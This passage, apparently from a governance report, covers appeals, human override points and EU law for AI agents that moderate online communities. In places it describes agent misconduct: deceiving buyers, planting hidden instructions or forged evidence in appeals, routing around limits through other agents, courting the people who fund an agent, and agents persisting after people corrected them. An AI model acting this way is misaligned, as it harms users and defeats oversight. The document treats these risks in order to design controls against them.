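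Arbel and colleagues accept that owners should answer for some harms but think this would solve only a small share of the problem. They expect agents to pursue goals in ways their owners cannot predict, which would limit how much harm even a careful owner could prevent. That argument is weak for an agent like Anchor, whose instructions called for conflict, but stronger for an assistant that starts deceiving buyers after its owner told it only to sell lenses. Even then, a penalty could give the owner a reason to supervise the assistant more closely or stop using it.

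Penalties on owners also make mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of a site with 43,000 posts a day, about 61 of every 100 removals were wrong. Taking a deposit automatically after each removal would mostly punish owners whose agents had followed the rules. If a ban applied to the owner, someone with 60 assistants could lose access for all of them because of one wrong decision.

A host that keeps the deposits it takes would also profit from convicting innocent agents. The cheating host in Study 4 upheld all 55 of its false reports even without this incentive. An independent party should therefore hold the deposits and release them to the host or a victim only after checking the evidence and hearing from the owner.

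## How a decision by a governing agent can be appealed

A wrong penalty does more damage when it reaches the owner as well as the agent, so owners need a way to challenge it. An appeal asks someone to look at a decision again, and it has several parts that can fail separately. On the camera forum, where the administrator banned an assistant for posting forty genuine listings in an hour, they would be:

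1. **Notice.** The owner learns that the ban exists.
2. **Reasons.** The owner learns which rule the administrator applied, and to which listings.
3. **Standing.** The forum recognises the owner's right to complain.
4. **A different reviewer.** Someone other than the administrator examines the listings.
5. **A remedy.** The reviewer can restore the account and its ratings, and perhaps refund fees.
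6. **A change to the rule.** If the administrator applied the rule correctly and the result was still wrong, someone can amend the rule.

Moltbook's shadow bans failed at the first part, since they came without notice. Platforms for human users have worked on these problems for longer.

### How human platforms handle appeals

In 2018, a group of civil society organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for content moderation. Under the Principles, platforms should publish how much they remove, tell affected users why, and offer an appeal. The appeal should go to a person or panel that took no part in the first decision, allow the user to add information, and end with an explanation of the result. The Principles have no legal force, but many platforms adopted appeals voluntarily.

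Offering an appeal may not make users feel better treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal in an online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people feel more in control or see an automated moderation decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, the use of automation and inconsistent enforcement. A host should judge its appeal system by the errors it corrects, since satisfaction scores may barely change.

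Meta's Oversight Board adds a reviewer from outside the company. Its members choose a few cases from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and their ruling on a post binds Meta. They can also recommend rule changes, and Meta must respond publicly but need not adopt them. According to the Board's annual report for 2023, users submitted almost 400,000 appeals that year and the Board issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. A body like this can improve the rules for everyone, but it gives an individual user almost no chance of a hearing.

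### Three rights in EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, turns several parts of an appeal into legal rights. Article 17 of the adopted text from the Council of the EU requires every company that hosts other people's content to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules. The statement must include the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. It is due by the day the restriction begins, which leaves little room for shadow bans.

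Article 17 does not require reasons for decisions about "deceptive high-volume commercial content", an exception that an AI moderator could easily misapply. The forty camera listings were genuine, so their owner was entitled to reasons. But an administrator that had mistaken them for spam might send none, and the owner would then not learn of the mistake.

Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free internal system that accepts complaints for at least six months after a decision. Both people who post content and people who report illegal content can use it. A buyer who reported a fraudulent listing could therefore contest the forum's decision to leave it up. The platform must explain its answer and promptly reverse a decision that proves unfounded.

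Qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means", so a second AI agent cannot handle the whole appeal. But the wording does not clearly require a person to read every case, and a platform might argue that one employee checking a sample of the agent's decisions is enough supervision.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body of their choice. The body must be independent of both sides, and its members' pay cannot depend on who wins. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body cannot force the platform to comply, but the user can still go to court.

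Small firms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 unless they run a site that the EU has designated as very large. EU rules generally define a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The company behind the camera forum would therefore have to give its members reasons for its decisions but not a way to appeal them. The exemption makes less sense when an agent moderates, because a few people can now run a site where the agent makes thousands of decisions a day. The exemption would probably have covered Moltbook under Schlicht, but Meta is far too large to qualify.

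### Whose right it is

The DSA gives these rights to a "recipient of the service", defined as "any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service". An AI agent is neither a human being nor a legal entity such as a company, so it has no right of its own to be given reasons or to appeal. These rights most plausibly belong to the agent's owner, who uses the forum through the agent. The EU adopted the law in 2022, before agents commonly had their own accounts. A court might still have to decide whether an owner who has never visited a site "uses" it.

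Article 20 doesn't require owners to write their own complaints, so an AI assistant could read the notice, collect the evidence and draft the appeal. The host should check that the owner authorised the appeal, especially if losing it costs money.

Notice is a bigger problem because Article 17 applies only if the host knows the recipient's electronic contact details, and a host that deals only with agents may not have them. The owner of a banned assistant might then hear about the ban only if the assistant reports it. Collecting owners' email addresses at registration would solve this for most accounts.

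### What a reversal rate shows

Users in the EU win many of their appeals. The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) and the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies under Article 21. It also includes figures from platforms' own reports, which Maynard added up in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website.

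| Type of appeal | Period | Number | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints (European Commission) | About two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal complaints (Maynard) | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, fully or partly |
| Outside bodies (European Commission) | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
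| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

The last two rows differ because platforms often do not send the disputed content. After 30 days without it, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, as it did 7,378 times. A default decision is evidence that the platform did not cooperate, not that it was wrong. Missing content is the biggest problem in disputes about suspended accounts. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind, the Centre had reviewed the content and decided fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in only 35% of those.

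At User Rights, an outside review body in Berlin, 84.4% of the cases concluded in 2025 went against the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, puts the rate at 72.1% among cases that received a substantive legal review. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is needed.

Even a rate based only on full reviews describes just the decisions people appealed. Users have more reason to contest decisions they think are wrong, so the Commission's 30% does not mean that platforms get 30% of all decisions wrong. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of its 2023 cases, but that figure is even less representative because the Board chose those cases itself.

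A successful appeal may also change nothing, because outside decisions are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's handling of the content matched User Rights' view in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% on Meta's platforms. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published on 13 November 2026, also found problems with putting decisions into effect. It concludes that the system works but is still developing, and reports further problems with fees, the exchange of case information, eligibility decisions and how platforms tell users about the outside bodies.

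Outside review also has a narrow purpose. The Commission says 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether such a decision was consistent with the platform's policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. An owner who objects that the rule itself is unfair would probably need a different kind of appeal.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

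In agent communities, the reviewer may be a copy of the agent that made the first decision. Human platforms have a milder form of this problem. In the earlier example of a site with 43,000 posts a day, the moderator wrongly removed more posts (1,264) than it correctly removed (817), because violations were rare and it misjudged 3% of permitted posts. Suppose the owners appeal all 1,264 wrong removals.

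A reviewer that errs 10% of the time, independently of the moderator, would leave about 126 wrong removals standing, compared with 885 for a reviewer that repeats the moderator's mistakes 70% of the time. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for a real governing agent. But Wang and Song found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and two copies of one model would probably share more.

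The reviewer's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because appeals mainly involve the posts that the moderator found hardest. A copy of the moderator might also misjudge only 3% of permitted posts overall, rather than 10%, but it is most likely to misjudge those same hard posts.

The reversal rate can be just as misleading. In the table below, the moderator's removals are the same in every row, and both reviewers wrongly reverse 10% of the correct removals that reach them:

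| Who appeals | Reviewer | Appeals that succeed | Wrong removals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of wrongly removed posts, a tenth of rightly removed ones | Independent | 81% | 695 |
| All removed posts | Independent | 59% | 126 |
| All removed posts | Repeats 70% of mistakes | 22% | 885 |

Even with the highest appeal success rate, hundreds of mistakes go uncorrected because half of the wronged owners never appealed. A new reviewer that approves more of the moderator's mistakes could lower the rate from 59% to 22%, and the host might wrongly conclude that the moderator had improved.

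To measure the repeat rate directly, people could read a random sample of about 530 removals. At the assumed rates, about 320 of them would be wrong. The host could send those to the reviewer and count how many it upholds, which would give the repeat rate to within about five percentage points.

Using a different model to review an appeal should help, but it may not be enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checker can share an agent's blind spots if the two have the same model, context, evidence or objective. A different model that relies on the same incomplete record can repeat the error, and so can a person who sees only the agent's summary.

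The reviewer on the camera forum should therefore see the forty listings and the owner's reply before it sees the administrator's reasons. Photographs of forty different serial numbers might persuade even a reviewer running on the same model as the administrator that the listings were not duplicates. But a dishonest assistant could also use the appeal to send the reviewer forged photographs or hidden instructions, so the reviewer has to treat everything in it as evidence to check and never as a command.

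### When appeals cost nothing

People abandon many complaints because complaining takes effort. Until recently, people in the EU needed 11 to 20 clicks to use Meta's tool for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has promised to make the tool accessible within two clicks and to simplify its internal complaint process. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* says that these promises became legally binding on 30 November 2026 and that Meta has four months to carry them out.

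Filing an appeal that takes twenty clicks would be little effort for an agent, so its owner can tell it to appeal every removal. Wronged owners then no longer lose out because they were too busy to complain. But owners whose agents broke the rules can do the same, so an appeal becomes little evidence that anyone believes the decision was wrong.

Agents can also appeal the same decision repeatedly. If a reviewer reverses a correct removal 10% of the time, and each appeal is independent, a rule-breaker who appeals ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The forum could allow one appeal per decision unless the owner has new evidence. EU law similarly lets platforms refuse to take a dispute to an outside body if the same dispute has already been resolved. Maynard notes that Article 23 also lets them suspend people who persistently abuse the complaints system.

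The host could also charge a fee for each appeal and refund it if the appeal succeeds. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who used a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Complainants paid a noticeable fee to take a dispute to an outside body. If the complaint succeeded, the platform reimbursed the fee and paid the outside body. Platforms made more accurate decisions with this process in place. But the result depended on that fee structure, and the outside body's decisions were binding in the game, unlike those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

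On the camera forum, suppose a listing is worth $5 to its owner and an appeal costs $2, refunded if it succeeds. With a chance *p* of winning, the appeal is worth making if

5 × *p* > 2 × (1 − *p*)

which means *p* must be above about 29%. An owner whose listing broke the rules has only a 10% chance and should not bother. A wronged owner has a 90% chance with the independent reviewer and should appeal. With the reviewer that repeats 70% of mistakes, the wronged owner's chance is 30%, so the appeal is barely worth making. At a fee of $3 it would not be worth making at all. A fee can therefore filter out weak appeals only if the reviewer is good, and with a poor reviewer it also discourages the people the system should help.

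EU platforms cannot charge for internal complaints. Outside dispute bodies may charge users a nominal fee, but Sullivan and colleagues found that all eleven certified bodies are free. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so one that charged would lose cases to the free ones. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, when new rules cut the fee to zero. Sullivan and colleagues think free appeals encourage quantity over quality. Their industry partnership works with platforms, which pay for the disputes, but their concern would apply more strongly to agents than to people.

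A blockchain project called *Accord* (2026) charges more for appeals. Anyone can appeal a ruling by paying a fee, a bond and a bounty. Each appeal increases the panel from *N* jurors to 2*N* + 1, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen. This helps only if the jurors judge independently. If they were agents whose votes had a correlation of 0.5, the appellant would be paying for little extra information. By the formula used earlier for correlated votes, three jurors would provide as much information as 1.5 independent votes, seven as much as 1.75, and fifteen as much as about 1.9.

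### When decisions take effect in seconds

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. On the camera forum, a ban takes effect immediately, and buyers' assistants may find another seller within minutes. An owner who wins an appeal two months later may get the account back but find that its customers have left.

A different model could also shorten the wait by reviewing the ban within a minute. It could pass doubtful cases to a person, although people could read only a small share of them. The host could also delay some penalties until the review ends. For example, it could leave the forty listings up but stop the account from adding more, because a short delay in dealing with suspected spam does little harm.

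An appeal should not postpone the penalty for suspected fraud, or every fraudulent assistant would appeal at once and carry on selling. The forum could hide the listing immediately and hold any payments until the reviewer decides, so that neither side suffers a loss the forum cannot undo.

A reversal also has to reach everyone who acted on the original decision. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring a file does not retract a message an agent has already sent. If the forum told buyers' assistants that the seller was untrustworthy, the assistants may have saved that in their memories, and restoring the seller's account would not change it. The forum would need to send a correction to each assistant it had told.

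Finally, the host has to keep enough evidence for a late appeal. Article 20 gives users at least six months to file one, and a host might change its moderator's model several times in that period. The reviewer needs the original post and the rules in force on the day. In disputes before Appeals Centre Europe over suspended accounts, some platforms said they could not find the content behind a ban.

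### How rarely agent systems offer an appeal

Published agent systems rarely describe how to challenge an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about systems that can act through tools. These were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They looked for *contestability*, a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy.

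Only one of the 63 documents clearly described a way to appeal a governing agent's decision, and it was a general framework for contestable AI rather than a working agent system. None of the research papers clearly described one. Another 28 documents described contestability partially, 31 were unclear, and three showed that it was absent. By contrast, 37 clearly described how the system recorded an agent's actions. Four clearly described an independent checker, which an appeal also needs, and two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action.

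These numbers do not measure how many deployed systems have appeals. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that gave technical detail, one person did most of the labeling, and a company may describe its complaints process elsewhere. Many of the systems were also coding or browsing agents with no power over other members. Still, the review suggests that a host building a governing agent from published designs will find plenty of help with logging and very little with appeals.

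Shi and DiFranzo also warn that the person who needs a remedy is often not the one who authorised the agent. A photographer whose stolen picture appears in a camera listing may have no account on the forum. They recommend giving each action an identifier that outsiders can quote in a complaint without seeing the full log.

### A three-person panel with 72 hours

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) contains the most detailed appeal process in a design for agent communities. Ruan argues that the same agent should not plan work, carry it out and judge the result. The design divides these powers among a legislative branch that sets the rules, an executive branch that does the work, and a judicial branch that checks results and settles disputes.

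Ruan illustrates the judicial branch with an invented dispute. An agent checking international payments holds back €340,000 for a Brazilian trading company because of an unfavourable news report from 2023. The company's lawyers complain that the report is out of date. The appeal then takes three days:

1. The system appoints three people to decide within 72 hours. One works for the company that runs the payment system, one is a neutral examiner and one is a compliance specialist whom Singapore's financial regulator has authorised.
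2. The panel receives the agent's full reasoning record, which shows that it followed a written rule to escalate any unfavourable report from the previous 36 months.
3. The panel finds that the agent made no error but that the rule is too strict. It votes 3–0 to release the payment and recommends an exception for problems that a company has since put right.

The payment company adopts the exception after a 48-hour review and further checks. The ruling also goes into a searchable register so later panels can interpret the rule consistently. Ruan's *Governance by Design* recommends a similar register for agent societies in general.

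The dispute is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that the system works, but it does show why whoever reviews an appeal needs the power to change a rule. A reviewer who could only check whether the agent had followed its instructions would have upheld the decision, and the next company with an old news report would have had the same problem. The scenario also lets an outsider appeal, since the Brazilian company neither owned the agent nor chose its rules.

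Some of its assumptions are optimistic. One of the three judges works for the company whose decision is under appeal, although the other two could outvote that person. Ruan also treats the reasoning record as showing exactly why the agent acted. Secure hardware can prove that nobody altered the record, but not that the recorded reasoning caused the decision. The panel could have tested this by rerunning the check without the 2023 report.

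An appeal that takes three people and three days may be reasonable when €340,000 is at stake, but not for a $5 camera listing. The forum could save its panel for permanent bans and for groups of appeals that involve the same question about a rule.

Ruan's new exception applies only to future payments. A rule that is too strict will usually have affected other people already, and some of them will not have appealed. An AI administrator could easily rerun its earlier decisions under the amended rule, so one owner's successful appeal could restore hundreds of listings.

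## Where people can step in and override

An appeal starts only after a governing agent has acted, but people can also step in earlier, at an *override point*, a defined place in a process where a person can block, change or reverse what the agent does. Override points differ mainly in when they take effect.

Suppose the camera forum's administrator notices at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that 200 accounts describe their equipment in almost identical words. It concludes that one fraud ring runs them all and prepares to expel them. In fact a fraudster runs 30 of the accounts, and the other 170 belong to dealers who use the same listing software. Six kinds of override point could apply:

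| Override point | What triggers it | What the person sees | Time to act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Any request to expel a member | The request and the agent's evidence | No limit | The person approves all 200 at once |
| Delay with a veto | Any expulsion order, which takes effect after 24 hours | A notice of the pending expulsions | 24 hours | Nobody reads the notice in time |
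| Escalation | More than 20 expulsions in an hour | An alert, the 20 completed cases and the 180 waiting | No limit for the 180 | The agent expels 20 an hour and never triggers it |
| Reversal afterwards | A complaint or an audit | The log and the owner's evidence | Weeks or months | Dealers have already lost their customers |
| Suspension of the agent | Signs that the agent is malfunctioning | Recent decisions, error rates and complaints | Minutes, if expulsions have begun | The forum has no moderator, or the agent's helpers carry on |
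| A power the agent never receives | Any attempt to use it | A log entry for the refused attempt | No limit | The agent gets the same result another way |

Approval and a veto differ in what happens when nobody acts. If expulsions need approval from the company's staff, all 200 accounts will still be trading when staff return on Monday morning, including the fraudster's 30. If staff instead have 24 hours to veto the expulsions, that time will have run out and the forum will have expelled 170 honest dealers. The host can reduce the harm in both cases by freezing payments to the 200 accounts until someone reviews them.

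The way the administrator presents the request also matters. A tired employee might approve "expel fraud ring, 200 accounts" in ten seconds. Checking every account, at 15 minutes each, would take 50 hours, but checking a random 20 would take five. About 17 of those 20 would be honest dealers, which is reason enough to stop the whole batch. Sampling is less useful when mistakes are rare. If only 10 of the 200 were honest, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about a third of the time.

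### Making a stop take effect

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, provides a framework for choosing such controls. It sorts systems by who governs the agents. One organisation may run them all, several organisations may accept shared rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment that nobody governs. The camera forum belongs to the second group, because owners run their own assistants but accept the host's rules. The host can therefore cancel an expulsion on the forum, but it cannot erase it from the memory of a buyer's assistant that has already read about it.

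The framework separates controls that prevent a failure, such as approval, from those that limit the damage afterwards, such as a *cancellation window*. During this window, people can still undo a decision before it becomes binding. On the forum, the host could close the 200 accounts but keep their ratings, messages and unfinished sales for a week, so that it could restore the accounts intact. Reid and colleagues let each organisation choose which controls to use. They did not test how well the controls work together.

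They also suggest automatic limits on how fast an agent can act, similar to the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock markets, though they warn that setting the thresholds is difficult. At 20 expulsions an hour, the administrator would expel all 200 accounts in ten hours without triggering an alert, even if it wasn't trying to evade the limit. Adding a weekly limit of 50 expulsions would catch this.

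Switching off the administrator may not be enough if it has already passed the 200 cases to ten sub-agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent should also stop every agent it started, and that sub-agents should have a time limit in case the stop signal never reaches them.

A change in an agent's powers can also take effect too late. In one of their examples, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers and then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only when negotiations begin, before the correction, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Similarly, an administrator that checks its powers once a day could keep expelling members for hours after the host withdraws that power. The software should check the permission before every expulsion.

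If the administrator has no power to close accounts, nobody needs to be awake to stop it from using that power. But it might ask another agent to act for it. If the forum's billing agent can close accounts and assumes that any request from the administrator is authorised, the 200 dealers still lose their accounts. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The administrator could also hide every listing a dealer posts, which is close to expulsion. So the host needs to decide which outcomes, as well as which commands, require a person's approval.

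Telling an agent that it is wrong is a weak form of override. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 episode in the AI Village in which OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, which the agents took as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. They stopped only when a person stepped in to end the search.

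A reasonable arrangement for the camera forum would let the administrator freeze payments and hide suspicious listings for a limited time, but leave permanent expulsion to a person. The fraudster's 30 accounts could then do little harm overnight, and the 170 dealers would lose a day or two of sales.

### How many reviewers a forum would need

Expelling 200 members is unusual, but moderators remove posts all day. In the earlier example of a site with 43,000 posts a day, the moderator removed 2,081 of them, 1,264 by mistake. Reviewing every removal for three minutes would take 104 hours, which would require 13 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Because the site runs seven days a week and most people work five, the host would have to employ about 18 reviewers.

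Reviewing fewer cases saves most of that time, but different ways of doing so have different drawbacks. The table assumes that 40 of the removals also lead to a permanent ban, that each ban should get 15 minutes of review, and that bans are wrong as often as other removals.

| What people review | Cases a day | Hours a day | Mistakes they see | Mistakes they never see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every removal | 2,081 | 104 | 1,264 | 0 |
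| Removals that a second, independent model would reverse | 1,267 | 63 | 1,226 | 38 |
| One removal in ten, at random | 208 | 10 | 126 | 1,138 |
| Permanent bans only | 40 | 10 | 24 | 1,240 |

Checking the random sample and reviewing bans take about the same time. From the sample, the host can estimate that roughly 61% of removals are wrong, give or take six or seven percentage points, which is a good reason to fix the moderator. But the sample does little for the other 1,138 people whose posts the moderator wrongly removed. Reviewing bans protects 24 owners from the worst outcome but gives the host little information about ordinary removals. A host with 20 hours a day for review should probably do both.

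In the second row, people see almost all the mistakes for 60% of the work, but this depends on the second model making independent errors. With the 70% overlap assumed earlier for appeals, 885 wrong removals would never reach a person.

Reid and colleagues propose that the host set the workload by how many cases a reviewer can handle properly, which is 160 a day at three minutes each. If the queue grows beyond that, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or wait for more reviewers. With two reviewers, an administrator that needed approval for every removal could make only 320 a day. Many hosts would dislike this, because they use an agent for its speed. Reviewers could instead spend less time on each case, but they may then be approving removals without properly reviewing them.

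### Whether reviewers correct the machine

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise the mistakes they see. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, explains that researchers can measure this bias by counting how often people abandon a right answer for the system's wrong one.

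*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) took a similar approach with people from the US Military Academy and members of the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. They switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Those rates are fairly low, but the participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. A person reviewing a ban usually sees the agent's decision first.

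The effort required to override an AI also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Moderation software can give reviewers a similar reason to confirm a ban if confirming takes one click but reversing it requires a written explanation. The host should make both choices take equal effort.

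Reviewers can also add errors of their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened.

Green later used such findings to criticize oversight laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the job these policies give them. He also argued that promising oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its harm. On the camera forum, the company could answer every complaint by saying that an employee had approved the ban. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm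 at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the proposal.

Many of the experiments on automation bias used people with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. A moderator who knows cameras and has time to look may therefore do much better than the experiments suggest, although the survey covers too few studies to say how much better.

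Better tools might also help, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of supporting people who judge an AI system that is usually right, and concluded that giving them meaningful help is hard. Reid and colleagues warn that training models to perform better as agents could make the models' written reasoning harder for reviewers to follow.

A host can test its own reviewers without settling this debate. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping decisions known to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the host adds 50 wrong removals and reviewers reverse 30, they are catching about 60% of such mistakes, give or take 14 percentage points. If they did as well on the real cases, they would correct about 758 of the 1,264 wrong removals and leave 506. The host has to run the test at the normal workload, because reviewers who know they have plenty of time will do better.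 Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping some decisions for people to make without the agent, so they don't lose the skills they need to check it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written human oversight into its main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

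- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to fit a high-risk AI system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some exemptions apply in areas such as policing and border control.

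A safe state is harder to define for a moderator than for a machine tool. Stopping the camera forum's administrator would prevent further wrongful bans but would also let fraudulent listings through. The host would need a fallback, such as simple spam filters and a temporary hold on large payments.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 6*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

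Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover the camera forum's administrator. Stand-alone systems count as high-risk only in eight areas, which INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Moderating a marketplace is not among them. A governing agent could come closer to being covered if it decided who received jobs, or lost access to them, on a site where agents find freelance work for their owners. An agent that settles disputes for an outside body might raise questions under the justice category. For most moderating agents, the Digital Services Act's rule against fully automated decisions on complaints matters more, and it already applies.

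Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law puts too much weight on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The staffing example supports their argument. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias, but the host decides whether each reviewer gets 160 cases a day or 1,000.

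### Letting stakeholders fund or stop the agent

In the arrangements so far, the host's employees hold the power to override an agent. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving a share of that power to the people the agent affects. They would decide at regular intervals whether the agent may run and how much computing power it gets, and an agent given none would stop.

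Each verified person receives credits that only humans can hold. In each period, supporters contribute credits towards running the agent, and objectors contribute towards halting it. If the supporters contribute *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, their effective support is

*S*⁺ = (√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + …)²

The same formula gives the objectors' effective support, *S*⁻. The square roots make the number of contributors count for more than the size of any one contribution. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters give 4 credits each and one objector gives 36. The objector has contributed more than the supporters combined, 36 credits against 20, but *S*⁺ is (5 × 2)², or 100, and *S*⁻ is 36.

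The agent may run if it meets three conditions. An independent safety check must allow it, *S*⁺ must reach a minimum level, and *S*⁺ − *S*⁻ must reach a set margin. The margin for starting an agent can be higher than the one for continuing, so that small changes in support do not keep switching it on and off. An agent that meets the conditions receives a computing budget of

β = min(Γ, ρ(*S*⁺ − *S*⁻, μ))

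Here ρ converts net support into computing power, μ is a subsidy that increases the computing power given for the same net support, and Γ is a safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

Suppose the camera forum sets a starting margin of 50 and a continuing margin of 20. Each point of net support lets the administrator check 1,000 posts a day, up to a limit of 50,000. With five supporters and the one objector, net support is 64, so the administrator can check the full 50,000 posts a day when it starts. If one supporter withdraws, net support falls to 28, and the administrator keeps running but can check only 28,000 posts a day. If another withdraws, net support falls to zero and the administrator stops.

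The agent's computer chips would enforce the budget by running only with a signed digital licence that states the budget and an expiry date. They could do this without contacting anyone.

Cutting an agent's computing budget is a better check on how much it does than on how severe its decisions are. Expelling 200 dealers takes little more computing than removing 200 posts, and even the reduced budget covers 28,000 posts. The dealers would also have to wait until the next funding period to withdraw support, unless the forum had a separate emergency procedure. Chandra and colleagues want any halt to be a pause for review with due process, partly so that objectors cannot abuse it.

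As in quadratic voting, the square roots also let one person gain influence by posing as several. If the objector in the example posed as nine people giving 4 credits each, *S*⁻ would rise from 36 to 324 and the administrator would stop. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system has already verified that each contributor is a different person.

They think the design suits agents with a clear group of stakeholders, real disagreement about whether the agent should run, reversible effects and verifiable results. Their strongest candidates include agents that allocate electricity or shared scientific computing. They rate community moderation as a medium fit, mainly because nobody can cleanly verify whether a moderator's decisions caused harm. Personal assistants are a poor fit because each serves only one person, and weapons are a poor fit because their effects are irreversible.

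Nobody has tested the design with real people or a real agent. Chandra and colleagues support it with mathematical proofs, and their central result assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values the agent. An agent could also influence the people who decide its budget, an important problem that they leave open. The administrator might try to impress members by not penalising popular dealers just before a funding period, or by messaging members about how much fraud it had stopped.

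### Who holds the overriding person to account

Every override point gives a person some power that they can misuse. A forum employee might veto only the penalties that fall on the company's own assistants. Even with an entirely fair administrator, the forum would then resemble the simulated host that enforced the rules on everyone except its own organisation.

The forum can record each override with the person's name, the reason and the evidence they saw. It could then publish how often people reverse penalties for different groups of owners. If employees reversed 60 of 100 penalties against the company's assistants and 10 of 100 against everyone else's, the difference might have an innocent explanation, but someone would have to give it to an auditor. Owners should also be able to appeal a human override in the same way as a decision by the agent, since a person who cancels a fraudster's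 expulsion can harm buyers.

For decisions as large as the 200 expulsions, the forum could copy the EU's rule for biometric matches and require two people to check the evidence separately. Separate checks protect more against carelessness than against pressure from a shared manager. Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key that signs an agent's licence has the real authority over the agent, and they suggest giving the key to a regulator, an independent escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives. If five owners' representatives each held part of the key and at least three had to sign, the company could not restart a suspended administrator on its own.

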